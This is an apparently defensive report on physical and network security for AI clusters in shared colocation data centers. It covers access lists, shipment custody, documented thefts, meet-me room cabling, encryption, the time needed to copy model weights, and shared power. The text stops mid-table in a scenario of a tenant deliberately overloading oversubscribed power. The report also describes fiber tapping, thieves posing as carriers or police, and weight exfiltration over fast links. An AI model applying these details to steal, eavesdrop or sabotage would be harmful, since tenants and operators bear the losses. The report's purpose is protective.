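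The operator's staff who can enter a tenant's space may also help prepare the records of who entered it. Equinix's job advertisement *IBX Customer Operations Technician IV* lists duties that include assigning locks and keys, helping to create access reports for customers and installing customers' equipment. If a technician misused this access, the tenant might be relying on that technician's team for the report. A tenant with its own reader or camera can compare its records with the operator's.

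Equinix's terms with Transport for London also require Equinix to contact the customer about any actual or attempted unauthorized access to the customer's cage or cabinet. The customer may audit its space and the common areas once a year at its own expense. The notice requirement probably doesn't cover an Equinix technician who enters with permission and then does something he shouldn't, because the entry was authorized.

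### Everyone who can reach an ordinary cage

Suppose a company rents a private cage from Equinix with the standard gate and camera, and orders nothing extra. The following people could lawfully reach its equipment:

- The company's own employees with permanent badges.
- Vendors with a work visit ticket, such as a server maker's repair engineer. Some operators also want someone to watch them. QTS's *Data Center Rules and Regulations* require on-site supervision of customer and contractor personnel.
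- Guests of the company's badge holders, in groups of up to five.
- Auditors working for the company, and regulators with authority over it.
- Smart Hands technicians, when the company places an order.
- Other Equinix staff and contractors who maintain what Equinix supplies, including the gate, the camera and the power circuits.
- Guards who respond to an alarm or escort a visitor.
- Fire crews and other emergency services, as well as police with a warrant.

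Equinix makes the tenant responsible for cleaning its own space, so cleaners are not on the list by default. They join it if the tenant orders a cage clean-up through Smart Hands or hires a cleaning firm. The rules may differ elsewhere. The Dallas lease lets the landlord in to clean. A contract clause that names Digital Realty, collected in Law Insider's *Raised Access Floor Systems Sample Clauses*, calls for trained personnel, typically the building's janitorial contractor, to clean the raised floor areas every week, though it may not apply inside customers' cages.

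Each control removes different people from the list:

| Control | Who loses access | Who can still get in |
|---|---|---|
| No permission to bring guests | Guests | Everyone else |
| No Smart Hands orders | Smart Hands technicians, and cleaners who come through that service | Everyone else, including Equinix's maintenance staff |
| Dual-factor entry | Nobody on the list, only people with a stolen or borrowed card | Everyone on the list |
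| Two-person rule | Anyone on their own | Any two people with access |
| Exit reader | Nobody | Everyone, with a better record of when they left |
| Tenant's reader working with Equinix's | Anyone without a card for the tenant's system | Equinix staff with one of the two cards |
| All Equinix access devices removed | Equinix's technicians, guards and contractors, unless the tenant lets them in | The tenant's people, and Equinix in an emergency |
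| Tenant's own locks on the cabinets | Nobody from the cage, but people without cabinet access can't open the doors | Anyone the tenant has given cabinet access |

None of these options keeps out fire crews, who can force a door. Only removing Equinix's devices ends routine entry by the operator's staff, and it's likely to be the most inconvenient option. If a circuit fails at three in the morning, someone from the tenant has to be available to open the gate, and Equinix won't accept responsibility for any delay.

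For many tenants, it may be better to leave Equinix's reader on the gate and put their own locks on the cabinets. An electrician could then enter the cage to fix a power circuit, or a guard could respond to an alarm, but neither could open the cabinets. The tenant would still have to unlock a cabinet for remote hands, and Equinix holds the tenant responsible for delays there too, but a delay at one cabinet is usually a smaller problem than a delay at the gate. A tenant with open racks would first have to replace them with closed cabinets.

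## Corridors, loading docks and recorded break-ins

A tenant can decide who opens its cage, but every server must cross shared space to reach it. On the way, people the tenant hasn't approved may handle the server, and other tenants may see it.

### How a server gets in

An Equinix customer has to open a shipment order at least 24 hours before a delivery, according to Equinix's *Inbound Shipments to an IBX*. The order lists the carrier, the arrival date, the number of boxes and the cage number. The table shows a server's path from the truck to the cage, assuming the tenant's own engineer collects it.

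| Step | Who has the server | What record exists |
|---|---|---|
| Truck | The carrier | The carrier's tracking number, which the tenant also enters in the order |
| Loading dock | The carrier until the driver has unloaded, then Equinix | A "received" entry in the order's timeline, and an email to the tenant |
| Storage area | Equinix, for up to five business days | The order, which stays open |
| Unpacking room | The tenant's engineer | The order, which Equinix marks as completed |
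| Freight lift and corridor | The tenant's engineer | Footage from any cameras on the route |
| Cage | The tenant | The gate's entry log, which shows who came in but not what they brought |

The timeline shows how many boxes arrive, so the tenant should notice soon if the carrier loses one. But Equinix completes the order once the shipment leaves the dock, so the timeline doesn't show whether every box reached the cage. Equinix also disclaims liability for equipment that goes missing "during packaging and shipping", and a tenant should ask whether that includes the days in storage.

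The tenant can pay Equinix to move and unpack the server. A technician then has custody of it until it reaches the cage. Equinix does the same with any shipment that nobody has collected after ten days, and bills the tenant. If it can't deliver the shipment because the cage is full or has restricted entry, it treats the shipment as abandoned and liquidates it after 40 days. A tenant with a two-person rule on its gate could therefore lose a shipment it doesn't collect on time.

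Under Equinix's *Unannounced Shipments to an IBX*, a site accepts up to five packages without an order if one person can carry them. The tenant must approve the packages before they go to its cage, so it can refuse anything it didn't order.

Telehouse's *London Docklands Campus Guide* (2023) describes a stricter handover at a campus of five data centers. Security staff sign for each delivery and give it a unique reference. Whoever collects the delivery must quote the reference and show government ID, which should stop another company's engineer from taking the wrong box.

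According to Steadfast's *Colocation Policies*, building security or dock agents, rather than the colocation company, often sign for shipments, so the company can't guarantee that anyone inspects a package before accepting it. This is likely where the colocation company rents part of a larger building and someone else runs the dock.

Makers often ship AI servers already mounted in a cabinet, and a full cabinet can weigh more than a tonne. Telehouse's freight lifts have capacities of 2 to 10 tonnes, depending on the building. The American operator Expedient's *Equipment Removal, Shipping, Receiving and Storage Policy* (2014, last updated July 2025) requires the carrier's crew to unpack a loaded cabinet and take it to its position on the floor, so a large AI delivery can bring the crew right up to the tenant's other machines. Expedient's staff escort the crew through the secure doors, and the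 company strongly recommends that the tenant send someone too.

A tenant that keeps spare parts on site needs storage for longer than a few days. Equinix's *Flex Space* offers single-occupant storage rooms and, at two Silicon Valley sites, shared storage measuring 3.6 by 4 by 5 feet, enough for a few boxed servers. The rooms have solid doors with hand readers and cards, but other tenants presumably also have access to shared storage. Spares that would be expensive to lose are probably better kept in the tenant's own cage. They would have to be unboxed first, because Equinix bans cardboard boxes from the colocation floor as a fire risk.

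365 Data Centers' *Shipping and Receiving* (2022) instead had staff put packages straight into the customer's cage or cabinet, tagged with the date and time. This kept servers out of a shared storage room, but the operator's staff had to enter the tenant's space for each delivery.

### How a failed disk gets out

A failed disk may still hold readable data. The tenant often can't erase the data, because the disk no longer responds to commands. If the disk is under warranty, the manufacturer may want it back.

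When a tenant's engineer removes a failed disk from an Equinix site, Equinix's *Outbound Shipments from an IBX* requires an order 24 hours in advance, whether a courier collects the disk or the engineer carries it out. The engineer has custody until he leaves the building or hands the disk over at the dock. After a handover at the dock, the courier has custody, with a tracking number, until the disk reaches the manufacturer.

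Equinix tracks everything that leaves through the lobby, but at the dock it tracks only items worth more than $1,000. A broken disk is worth little as hardware, whatever data it holds, so it could leave through the dock without being tracked. A tenant that wants Equinix to have a record of each disk should send them out through the lobby. The tenant should also keep its own list of serial numbers, since an engineer could easily carry out an undeclared disk in a pocket.

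Equinix asks tenants not to seal outgoing boxes until its staff have recorded the serial numbers. An engineer who leaves an open box with them has to trust that nothing will be removed before someone else closes it. It would be safer for the engineer to wait for the check and then apply a seal.

Expedient requires a tenant to have a ticket at least one business day before removing any item, regardless of its value, unless the tenant brought it in the same day. Staff then record details such as the make, model and serial number of items leaving through either the lobby or the dock.

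The tenant may not have anyone at the data center. DE-CIX, which runs internet exchanges, provides some customers with rack space in Digital Realty's buildings. According to DE-CIX's *Release Notes*, a customer can have Digital Realty's staff remove a machine from the rack, pack it, label it and give it to a courier. The customer identifies the machine by its rack number and its position in the rack, so a mistake in either could send off the wrong one. If the request also included the serial number, the technician could check that it was the right machine.

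Leaving old equipment in the building is risky too. Cologix's *Policies and Procedures* (2023) allows the operator to remove disconnected or unused equipment from a customer's cage without notice if the customer hasn't removed it. Telehouse may dispose of an outgoing box that isn't collected within 30 days. If the box contains disks, the tenant might not know who ended up with them.

The usual way to avoid these problems is to destroy the disk on site. Many server makers sell a support option that lets customers keep failed disks instead of returning them. Telehouse arranges disposal with certified destruction documents, though its guide doesn't promise that the destruction happens on campus. A tenant can ask for on-site destruction, send someone to watch, and check the serial numbers on the certificate against its own list. Encryption protects the data on any disk that leaves the site intact,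 as long as the key isn't stored with the disk.

### Watching, following and tampering

Equinix asks tenants to label each package with the company's name and a code that includes the floor and cage number. DE-CIX requires the end customer's name, the room and the rack. These labels help staff deliver the package, but they also show anyone passing by who owns it and where it is going. They conflict with CPNI's advice to use coded labels, so a tenant could ask whether the operator would accept a code name.

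The boxes often also show the manufacturer's name. A rival with one cabinet in the building could learn roughly when its neighbor is expanding, whose hardware it buys and which contractors it uses. Cologix immediately ends the access of any badge holder caught "intelligence gathering", but guards would struggle to enforce that rule against someone who only looks. Using plain outer packaging and moving deliveries quickly from the dock to the cage would probably protect tenants better than the rule does.

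Tailgating is a particular problem when people are moving large equipment. A mantrap helps prevent it at the front entrance, but a pallet doesn't fit in one, so Equinix sends anything too big for the front door through the loading dock. Some docks have their own version of the mantrap. Uniti Fiber (2024) has staff unload goods into a dock room and close the outer door before moving them further in.

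Uniti Fiber may leave both sets of doors open for a very large shipment, which is when a stranger could most easily walk in behind the crew. An alarm for doors left open, like the one at Digital Realty's German sites, is less useful when the crew has a good reason to keep the doors open. The operator needs a guard at the opening until the last crate is inside.

Goods are also exposed while they wait in dock and unpacking rooms. Uniti Fiber says its dock room isn't a secure location and tells customers to move their goods out promptly. One Telehouse building has an unpacking room on each of six floors, open at any hour to customers with service on that floor. Telehouse warns them not to leave valuables there unsupervised. Someone with access to such a room could steal, swap or alter a part.

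A tenant can make this harder in several ways:

- **Seals.** The sender closes each crate with a numbered seal that shows signs of opening, and sends the number separately. Equinix may open a box if the tenant orders a scan of the packing list and the list isn't on the outside, so a tenant that uses seals should skip the scan or attach the list to the crate.
- **Serial numbers.** The engineer compares the server and its main parts with a list from the manufacturer. This catches a swapped server but not necessarily an altered one, which could matter a great deal if the server will hold model weights.
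- **Escorts.** Telehouse's staff will escort a tenant's couriers for an hourly fee, with a minimum charge of 30 minutes.
- **Timing.** The engineer meets the truck and takes the server straight to the cage, so it never goes into storage.

Meeting the truck is probably the most useful of these for a few expensive servers. It is less practical for a cluster that arrives in dozens of shipments, unless the tenant has staff at the site throughout.

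### Break-ins at shared sites

In two well-documented cases, thieves took equipment that was already installed. Both sites had much weaker security than large operators now advertise.

The first was in New York on May 2, 2004, when thieves took 51 pieces of network equipment from a floor of a Verizon building where four rival carriers kept their racks. eWeek's *Verizons Spring Break-In* (2004) reports that the police put the loss at $433,000, or about $8,500 per piece, and that the equipment would have fit in two duffel bags. Some of the carriers lost service to Midtown Manhattan for a full business day.

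The floor's main door had no working lock, and people routinely left it open. Workers had taken down the cameras at the building's main entrance for an upgrade. The one guard on duty was mainly there to watch the fire alarms. Verizon told eWeek that security was an integral part of its work. Verizon later added a keypad to the floor's main door, according to eWeek's unnamed sources, but people still sometimes left the door open.

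The second case was in Chicago, where C I Host rented about 10,000 square feet on the third floor of an eight-story building. Miner (2007) reports in *Insecure Servers* that any tenant could buzz visitors in from the street. On October 2, 2007, thieves cut through a wall, attacked an employee with a Taser and took about 20 servers. Data Center Knowledge described the wall as exterior, but Miner found plaster dust on the hallway carpet outside C I Host's space, so the thieves probably came in from the shared hallway.

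The size of the loss is uncertain. Police put the stolen equipment at $15,000, but one customer, James Ruffer, claimed that his alone was worth $20,000. Ruffer estimated that the dozen or more customers preparing to sue had lost about $750,000 in equipment and business. That figure may include earlier incidents, since their lawyers planned to sue over those too.

Thieves had also struck the site in August 2005, September 2005 and September 2006. *C I Host Responds to Chicago Intrusion* (Miller, 2007) also reports that C I Host's lawyer objected to calling all four incidents robberies. He said that only two were robberies, which involve violence or threats, and that the other two were break-ins in which someone stole things. He admitted a flaw in the company's security but blamed the building's security too.

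The police, the customers and C I Host all seem to have suspected inside help. The thieves chose a spot in the wall where nothing blocked their way, and took only the most expensive servers from Ruffer's locked cabinet. When Miner visited with a customer, the guard checked the customer's ID, ignored Miner, and left them both in the server room. An insider could have learned the layout from one such visit. Another customer had lost four servers the year before. It then fastened its machines to the cabinet with metal cable and lost none in 2007.

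Verizon had another theft that December, at a data center in London. According to press reports at the time, the thieves dressed as police officers, tied up the staff and took computer equipment. Police are among the few outsiders guards expect to admit without a booking, so guards should call the police station before opening the door.

The thieves in New York and Chicago probably wanted hardware to resell. Circuit boards for network equipment hold little customer data, and in Chicago the thieves picked out expensive models. But anyone who steals a server also gets its disks, so the customers may have lost control of their data even if the thieves had no interest in it.

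### Thefts on the way to the data center

AI hardware gives thieves more to gain. A single server with eight high-end AI chips can cost several hundred thousand dollars, comparable to the entire New York haul. But it is much harder to carry off, since it usually weighs more than 100 kilograms.

The recent figures on theft cover goods in transit and in warehouses, not at data center docks. *Organized crime is building an AI hardware cargo theft economy* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites data from the analytics firm Verisk CargoNet on cargo thefts of all kinds. These thefts fell from 3,854 in 2024 to 3,594 in 2025, but their average value rose from about $200,000 to nearly $275,000. In the first quarter of 2026, CargoNet counted 767 thefts worth $132 million.

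The 2026 figures don't clearly continue the rise, since they average about $172,000 per theft, compared with about $202,000 for the 2025 total of $725 million. CargoNet's higher average for 2025 presumably leaves out thefts of unknown value. The totals also include goods unrelated to AI. Overhaul, a company that sells supply-chain security, says electronics made up 22 percent of thefts in 2025.

Individual cases are better evidence that thieves want AI hardware. In December 2024, thieves took more than $7 million of Nvidia chips from a California warehouse within a day of their scheduled delivery to the server maker Supermicro. In June 2026, investigators near Chicago recovered about $1 million of data center equipment stolen in Florida. An Overhaul executive told Rogelberg that crime rings smuggle AI hardware to countries under American export bans, such as China. The black-market price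 of one Nvidia workstation chip there more than doubled in the first half of 2026.

Thieves pose as legitimate carriers to collect shipments, and in April 2026 the FBI warned that criminals were using hacked systems and fake emails to reroute freight. Some of these methods could work at a data center's dock, where a false driver with the right paperwork might leave with a tenant's servers. Before releasing anything, dock staff should check the driver and vehicle against the tenant's order. If the details have changed, they should call the tenant on a number already on file.

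## Meet-me rooms and the cables between tenants

The cables that connect a tenant's servers to a network run mostly through space the tenant doesn't control. Many lead to the meet-me room, where they connect to carriers, the companies that sell network links to the outside world.

### Why the rooms exist

A meet-me room saves a lot of cable. If 100 companies in a building each wanted a direct cable to every other company, the building would need 4,950 cables between cages. If each company instead runs one bundle of fiber to a central room, the building needs 100 long runs, and a technician can join any two companies with a short patch cord.

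Carriers also needed a place to meet that none of their rivals controlled. The Center for Land Use Interpretation's *One Wilshire* profiles a Los Angeles office tower that became a carrier hotel, a building full of network companies' equipment. In the 1980s, the local phone company, Pacific Bell, banned competitors from its nearby switching station, so the long-distance carrier MCI put its own microwave station on One Wilshire's roof. By the early 2000s, space in the tower's meet-me room usually cost more than $250 per square foot per month, while downtown offices averaged $1.75.

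The meet-me room is usually shared space itself. *Digital Realty Sees Growing Interest in Its Meet-Me Rooms* (2005) describes rooms of 5,000 to 10,000 square feet with many tenants inside. The smallest of these would be as big as the largest cages CoreSite sells.

### From the order to the switch

Suppose an AI company with a cage at an Equinix site wants a link to a carrier. Under Equinix's *Order Cross Connects with a Letter of Authorization (LOA)*, the carrier first issues a letter that identifies its end of the connection and permits Equinix to use it. An AI company employee who has ordering permission then uploads the letter to the customer portal and picks a port on the company's panel.

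Equinix then installs the cable. It starts at the carrier's panel, which may be in the meet-me room or in the carrier's own cage, and typically follows trays above the corridors and other companies' space. If the carrier is on another floor, the cable also goes through a riser, a vertical shaft for pipes and cables. The cable ends at the demarcation panel in the AI company's cage. In its *Cross Connects FAQs*, Equinix promises up to three cross-connects within 24 hours.

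Inside the cage, a small covered channel carries the fiber from the panel to the first cabinet, where an engineer plugs it into the company's switch. The company can pay for remote hands to do this. For another fee, Equinix measures the light on the finished link and checks that each end receives what the other sends.

If the link fails, Equinix tests only the part between the two demarcation panels. If that part works, the company pays for the test and has to look for the fault in its own equipment or the carrier's. An Equinix glossary describes cross-connects as "simply physical media, not circuits". The company is buying only a fiber cable, so any encryption has to come from the equipment at the ends.

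The company can't inspect most of the route either. Equinix's *Customer Installation Guidelines* allow only Equinix employees under the raised floor and bar customers from using the overhead trays in shared colocation areas. These rules also prevent neighbors from handling the cable. A tenant may even have to order a cross-connect between its own two cabinets in a shared area if their side panels have no cable openings.

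### Who enters the room and who does the patching

Equinix staff do the patching at Equinix sites, so customers rarely have a reason to enter a meet-me room. At some sites, though, another company runs the building's meet-me room. Equinix then brings the cable to its own panel in the room, and the other company makes the final connection. A tenant there has to ask about both companies to find out who handles its cables.

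Digital Realty has changed who runs its meet-me rooms. According to *Digital Realty Hands Off Meet-Me-Room Business* (2006), its chief executive called the rooms "an ancillary part" of the business, and the company handed the rooms in 10 buildings to Telx, a specialist. Under the two companies' *Meet-Me Room Management Agreement* (2007), Telx leased the entire room in each building and enforced rules that Digital Realty had approved. Digital Realty bought Telx in 2015, and its *56 Marietta Street* now names Digital Realty as the operator of the interconnection area in that Atlanta building.

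The customer guide from Telx (2013) shows that access rules varied between buildings. At 350 East Cermak, a Chicago carrier hotel that Digital Realty owned, a building badge admitted a customer to the building but not to Telx's meet-me room. At a Dallas site, visitors on the access list could exchange a driver's license for a badge to the interconnection area. Telx charged a one-time fee for the labor and materials of each cross-connect, so its own technicians presumably did the patching. Digital Realty's current rules may be stricter.

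STACK Infrastructure's *Meet Me Room Policy, Rules, and Regulations* (2025) is unusually detailed. It requires everyone who enters to have an escort, a badge, a biometric scan and an approved description of the job. Tenants normally don't touch even their own panels in the room. STACK makes the connections for them and inspects any new cabling before anyone switches on the equipment.

The 2021 version of STACK Infrastructure's *Meet Me Room Policy, Rules, and Regulations* let the company leave a contractor alone in the room once it had approved the plan and confirmed the location. The 2025 rules drop that sentence but reserve STACK's right to remain during the work "if deemed necessary", so the escort may not always stay. A tenant could ask STACK to commit to having an escort stay.

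An escort also has to understand the work. Someone who knows nothing about cabling can stop a visitor from opening the wrong cabinet but probably can't tell a correct patch from an incorrect one. NPSA's *Meet-me room risks for owners* (2023) therefore asks how the operator checks that the work matches the order. NPSA's *Meet-me room risks for users* (2023) warns tenants that they are unlikely to see the room's security for themselves. It recommends getting the details under a confidentiality agreement before signing a contract, and asking whether the operator's master keys open the racks.

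Someone could also reach a cable outside the meet-me room. At One Wilshire, the main fibers enter from under the street through closets in the walls of the parking garage, and about 1,800 conduits run through the stairwells and risers. The directory Baxtel lists CoreSite as the tenant in the fourth-floor meet-me room, while GI Partners owns the building. A company worried about its cables would have to ask CoreSite about the room and GI Partners about the garage.

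### Reading, observing, misconnecting and cutting

A person who can reach a fiber or its panel may be able to copy the traffic without interrupting it. Copying takes some of the light, so a tenant can record the light level at installation and watch for a drop. But a dirty connector or a sharp bend also reduces the light, and a small drop is easy to miss. Digital Realty's *Cross Connect* advertises "elevated protection against threats" from private connections. A private cable keeps traffic off the public internet, where many more people could attack it, but doesn't make the traffic unreadable to someone with access to the cable.

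Someone can also learn about a company without reading its traffic. The volume and timing might show when the company starts a large job, and the other end of the cable shows whom it does business with. STACK wants each cable label to give the room, rack, panel and port of both ends, and carriers add their name and a circuit number. These labels help staff but also reveal which carriers a tenant uses. As with deliveries, coded labels would help, and NPSA asks whether racks are anonymous enough to hide where data goes.

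Technicians sometimes connect a cable to the wrong port. On a mailing list for network operators, a customer complained that Equinix kept using "random patch panel ports" and nothing worked. In reply, Schmidt (2019, *Re: Equinix*) suggested picking the ports in Equinix's portal so that nobody had to copy them from a PDF. Equinix says its digital letters of authorization also check the data and reserve the port.

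Connecting a cable to the wrong port usually produces a dead link, which the tenant notices. If the port belongs to another company and its equipment is live, the two companies could exchange traffic unintentionally. Digital Edge's *Data Center Cross Connects* recommends that tenants ask whether the operator provides a record of each circuit that they can compare with their own records.

Cutting or unplugging a cable takes the least skill. It is also easy to do by accident in a room with thousands of similar cables. STACK requires anyone who disrupts a connection to report it immediately. Obsolete cables add to the risk because they crowd the trays. One Wilshire's owners have had crews remove them, a job the Center for Land Use Interpretation calls "cable mining".

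### What encryption hides

Encryption is the main defense against someone reading the traffic. A tenant can apply it at several levels:

| Method | What it hides | What someone at the cable can still see |
|---|---|---|
| MACsec, which encrypts Ethernet frames (the units of data that switches exchange) | The contents of each frame, including internet addresses | The hardware addresses at each end, and the size and timing of frames |
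| IPsec in tunnel mode, which wraps each internet packet in another | The contents and original addresses of each packet | The addresses of the two gateways, and the size and timing of packets |
| Optical-layer encryption, which scrambles the whole signal | The contents, the addresses and usually the volume | That the link exists, how fast it is and when it fails |

MACsec normally protects one link between two devices. If the device at the other end is a carrier's switch, the carrier decrypts the traffic there and can read whatever the tenant hasn't encrypted in some other way. IPsec can run from one of the tenant's sites to another, so the carriers in between see only encrypted packets. A company that doesn't trust its carrier should use IPsec, or rent a fiber or wavelength that lets it run MACsec or optical encryption between its own sites.

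Optical-layer encryption hides the volume of a tenant's traffic because the equipment sends a constant stream, even when the tenant has nothing to send. However, this encryption needs special hardware at both ends. A tenant using IPsec or MACsec can get some of the same benefit by padding its traffic, if its equipment supports this, but padding uses capacity.

MACsec and IPsec also check that the device at the other end has the right key. If a technician patches the cable into a stranger's port, a properly configured link won't come up. None of the three methods helps if someone cuts the cable.

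### Second entrances and second rooms

The usual protection against outages is a second path. Equinix promises that a cross-connect will be available at least 99.99 percent of the time, which allows about 53 minutes of downtime a year. Digital Realty advertises 99.999 percent, or about 5 minutes. If two cross-connects were each down for 53 minutes a year and failed independently, they would be down at the same time for only about a third of a second a year on average.

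In practice, two links are rarely so independent. An excavator can cut both if they enter the building through the same underground pipe, and a fire can stop both if they pass through the same meet-me room. Digital Edge notes that a tenant at a carrier-neutral site, where it can choose among carriers, can get its two redundant links from different companies. But the two carriers may use the same entrance, so the tenant should also ask for maps of the routes.

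Full separation requires entrances on different sides of the building, separate risers and a second meet-me room. One Wilshire has had a second room, designed for wireless carriers, since the early 2000s. It is on the 30th floor, and the first room is on the fourth.

A second path makes outages less likely, but it also gives an outsider another way to reach the traffic, so both paths need encryption. The tenant may watch the backup less closely because it is often idle.

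### Interception by intelligence agencies

In the best-documented cases of interception, government agencies copied the traffic. In 2006, Mark Klein, a retired AT&T technician, described Room 641A in an AT&T building in San Francisco. According to Klein and the AT&T documents he supplied, the company had installed splitters that sent a copy of the light on some of its internet links to equipment in the room. These included links to other carriers, much like the ones in a meet-me room. Klein said only people cleared by the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American electronic spying, could work there.

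The evidence for the copying is stronger than the evidence for what happened to the copies, because the government never confirmed what the equipment did. In 2008, Congress gave immunity from lawsuits to phone companies that had helped the government, and a judge dismissed the main case against AT&T the next year. The case had more effect on the law than on how companies protected their cables.

The 2013 reports had a bigger technical effect. That October, the Washington Post used documents from the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden to report that the NSA and its British counterpart, GCHQ, had copied data from links between Google's data centers and between Yahoo's. Both companies encrypted many of their users' connections, but they had left traffic between their data centers unencrypted because they considered those links private. Google had already begun to encrypt its links and sped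 up the work in 2013. Yahoo finished encrypting its links by the end of March 2014.

The big cloud companies now routinely encrypt traffic between their data centers, but that encryption doesn't necessarily cover the cable from a customer's cage to the cloud. Amazon, for example, offers MACsec on some of its dedicated connections but doesn't encrypt them by default.

Germany's foreign intelligence service ordered DE-CIX to provide copies of traffic from its Frankfurt internet exchange, whose equipment sits in colocation buildings. DE-CIX challenged the orders in court and lost in 2018.

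None of these was an attack by a neighboring tenant, and a company renting the next cage would not have had the access they relied on. AT&T owned the San Francisco building and installed the splitters. The Post reported that the 2013 collection happened on links outside the companies' data centers, with secret access through a telecommunications provider. DE-CIX knew about the German copying and objected to it.

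There seems to be no well-documented public case of a tenant reading a neighbor's cross-connect. That is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen, since a victim might never notice. Still, a tenant that wants to protect its cables should probably worry more about the companies that run them, and the governments that can give those companies orders, than about other tenants.

### A cluster in one suite or two halls

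An AI cluster has an internal network that connects its chips, and links to the outside. Digital Realty, for example, markets its sites to customers that move large amounts of data between their own AI hardware and Google's cloud. The outside links have to cross shared space, but the internal network may not, depending on where the developer puts the chips.

Suppose a developer has 1,000 chips, each with a 400-gigabit network port. If all the chips fit in one private suite, the network connecting them stays inside it. Only the outside links, perhaps four, run through the operator's cable trays, and the developer can encrypt that few without much trouble.

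Now suppose the operator has room for only 500 chips in each of two halls on different floors. For every chip to exchange data with the other hall at full speed, the developer needs 500 links of 400 gigabits through the shared riser. Designers often accept a slower connection between halls, but even a quarter of that capacity takes 125 links. A developer that treats these links as private and leaves them unencrypted makes the same assumption Google and Yahoo made before 2013.

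What an eavesdropper would get depends on how the developer divides the work:

- If each hall trains its own full copy of the model on different data, the halls mainly exchange gradients, the corrections that training makes to the weights.
- If the model is split between the halls, they exchange the intermediate results of its calculations.
- Some training methods store a piece of the weights on each chip and reassemble them at every step. If those pieces are spread across both halls, the weights themselves cross the riser over and over.

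One cable carries only a small part of this traffic, but someone in the riser might be able to reach the whole bundle.

A cut also disrupts the split cluster more. Chips in a training run usually wait for each other at every step, so losing the links between the halls can stop the whole job. A cluster in one suite could lose its outside links and keep training on the data it already has.

MACsec adds up to 32 bytes to each frame, which is about 2 percent of a 1,500-byte frame and a smaller share of the larger frames common in AI clusters. The bigger problem is that every switch needs hardware that can encrypt at full speed. MACsec also works only on Ethernet, while many AI clusters use a different kind of network, InfiniBand. Keeping the internal network in one room avoids both problems. If that isn't possible, the developer can ask for a separate conduit between the halls. The strictest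 security proposals for AI clusters call for protected cable runs.

### How long a copy of a model would take

A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Dividing that by the speed of the link gives the shortest possible transfer time. IBM's *Lowering Latency to Under 1.5 Milliseconds with Direct Link Colo* describes direct fiber links between its cloud and Digital Realty's customers at 1 or 10 gigabits per second, and Equinix Metal's *Dedicated Ports for Cross Connects and Fabric* offered up to 100. The model size and the 400-gigabit row are illustrative:

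| Link speed | Time to copy one terabyte |
|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes |
| 100 gigabits per second | 80 seconds |
| 400 gigabits per second | 20 seconds |

Real transfers are slower, because the storage may not keep up and other traffic uses the same link. At half the full speed, the copy would take 160 seconds over a 100-gigabit link. Storing the weights at two bytes each would double all the times in the table. Even so, a copy over a fast link could finish before anyone reads the first alert.

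These times, including the 80 seconds, cover the transfer alone. Someone listening to a cable gets only what the tenant sends over it, so they would have to wait until the developer moved the weights, for example to a second site. To start the transfer themselves, they would first need control of a computer inside the cluster that can read the weights.

A developer can make such a transfer much slower by limiting how fast data leaves the cluster. At 100 megabits per second, copying the same model would take about 22 hours, which gives the staff time to notice and stop it. The limit has to cover the backup link too. A cluster that mostly sends out text could probably work within that limit, but the links between two halls can't be limited this way because the training run needs their full speed.

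## Shared power, cooling and what they reveal

A tenant can encrypt the traffic on its cables and lock its cabinets, but its machines still depend on the building's shared power and cooling. Nearly all the electricity a server uses turns into heat, so every kilowatt a tenant draws adds load to both systems.

### The plant and where it reaches the tenant

Electricity usually comes from the utility, with generators as a backup. It passes through an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), whose batteries supply power in an outage until the generators start, and then through power distribution units. Each distribution unit feeds a few tens of cabinets, according to *Exploiting a Thermal Side Channel for Power Attacks in Multi-Tenant Data Centers* (Islam, Ren and Wierman, 2017).

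The table shows a typical arrangement, though buildings differ:

| System | What tenants share | Where it reaches the tenant | Who works on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Utility feed, generators, UPS, distribution units | Sockets above or below each cabinet | Electricians, and technicians from the UPS and generator makers |
| Air cooling | Chillers, cooling units and the hall's air | Floor tiles, ducts and the cage's mesh | Cooling contractors |
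| Liquid cooling | Chillers, pumps and the building's water loop | A heat exchanger in or near the tenant's space | Cooling contractors, sometimes with the server maker |
| Fire protection | Alarm panel, gas or water supply | Detectors and nozzles above the cabinets | Fire contractors and inspectors |
| Building controls | The computers that run the other systems | Meters and sensors on circuits, air and pipes | The operator's engineers and outside vendors, often remotely |

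Equinix encourages cage customers to buy circuits in pairs fed by different UPS systems. The customer can spread its load over both, but either circuit must be able to carry the whole load if the other fails. If two 10-kilowatt circuits each carried 8 kilowatts, a failure of one would leave the other with 16, overloading it. Equinix also gives each cabinet a maximum power draw, which it uses to work out how much cooling the cabinet needs.

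In most liquid-cooled clusters, a heat exchanger passes heat from the tenant's own coolant to the building's water loop. The two liquids stay separate, but a pump failure in the building's loop can still affect every tenant on it.

In October 2022, a battery fire in the basement of a South Korean data center run by SK C&C showed how much tenants depend on shared equipment. The operator cut power to the building so that firefighters could work safely. Kakao, a tenant that runs the country's main messaging app, had about 32,000 servers there and took more than five days to restore all its services.

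### Technicians and remote vendors

Much of the shared power and cooling equipment is on the roof, outdoors or in separate rooms, so most of the technicians who service it never enter a cage. They can still affect the machines inside. For example, an electrician can switch off a tenant's circuit at the distribution unit without appearing in the cage's entry log. A tenant that wants to know who could stop its machines therefore has to ask who has access to this equipment, as well as who can enter its cage.

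Outside makers of chillers, UPS units and control software often connect remotely to watch for faults, so they may not need to visit. The operator may let a vendor only read measurements, or also change settings. Someone who stole a login that allowed changes might be able to raise the temperature in a hall or shut down a pump.

Even a login that doesn't control equipment can help an attacker. In 2013, thieves who had stolen a refrigeration contractor's login to the network of Target, an American retailer, went on to take about 40 million payment card numbers. The contractor said it used the connection for billing and project management, not to run Target's refrigerators. A data center tenant can ask which vendors have remote access, whether the operator turns it on only when needed, and whether the control network is separate from the office network.

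The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) argues that these control systems matter more when the adversary is a capable government. The report covers single-tenant training sites, but its argument seems at least as strong for a shared building, where the tenant doesn't choose the vendors.

### Selling more power than the building has

An operator can earn more from the same equipment by selling more power capacity than it has installed. This usually works because tenants rarely all need their full power at once. In an example from Islam and colleagues, the operator sells 240 kilowatts on equipment designed for 200. Contracts typically limit each tenant's normal use to about 80 percent of what it bought and allow occasional use of the rest. Eighty percent of 240 is 192, so the total normally stays under 200.

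Now suppose that one tenant has bought 30 of the 240 kilowatts and wants to cause an overload. The figures in this table are illustrative:

| | Ordinary hour | Busy hour |
|---|---|---|
| Other tenants' use, out of 210 kW bought | 158 kW | 175 kW |
| Total if this tenant uses 24 kW | 182 kW | 199 kW |
| Total if this tenant uses its full 30 kW | 188 kW | 205 kW |

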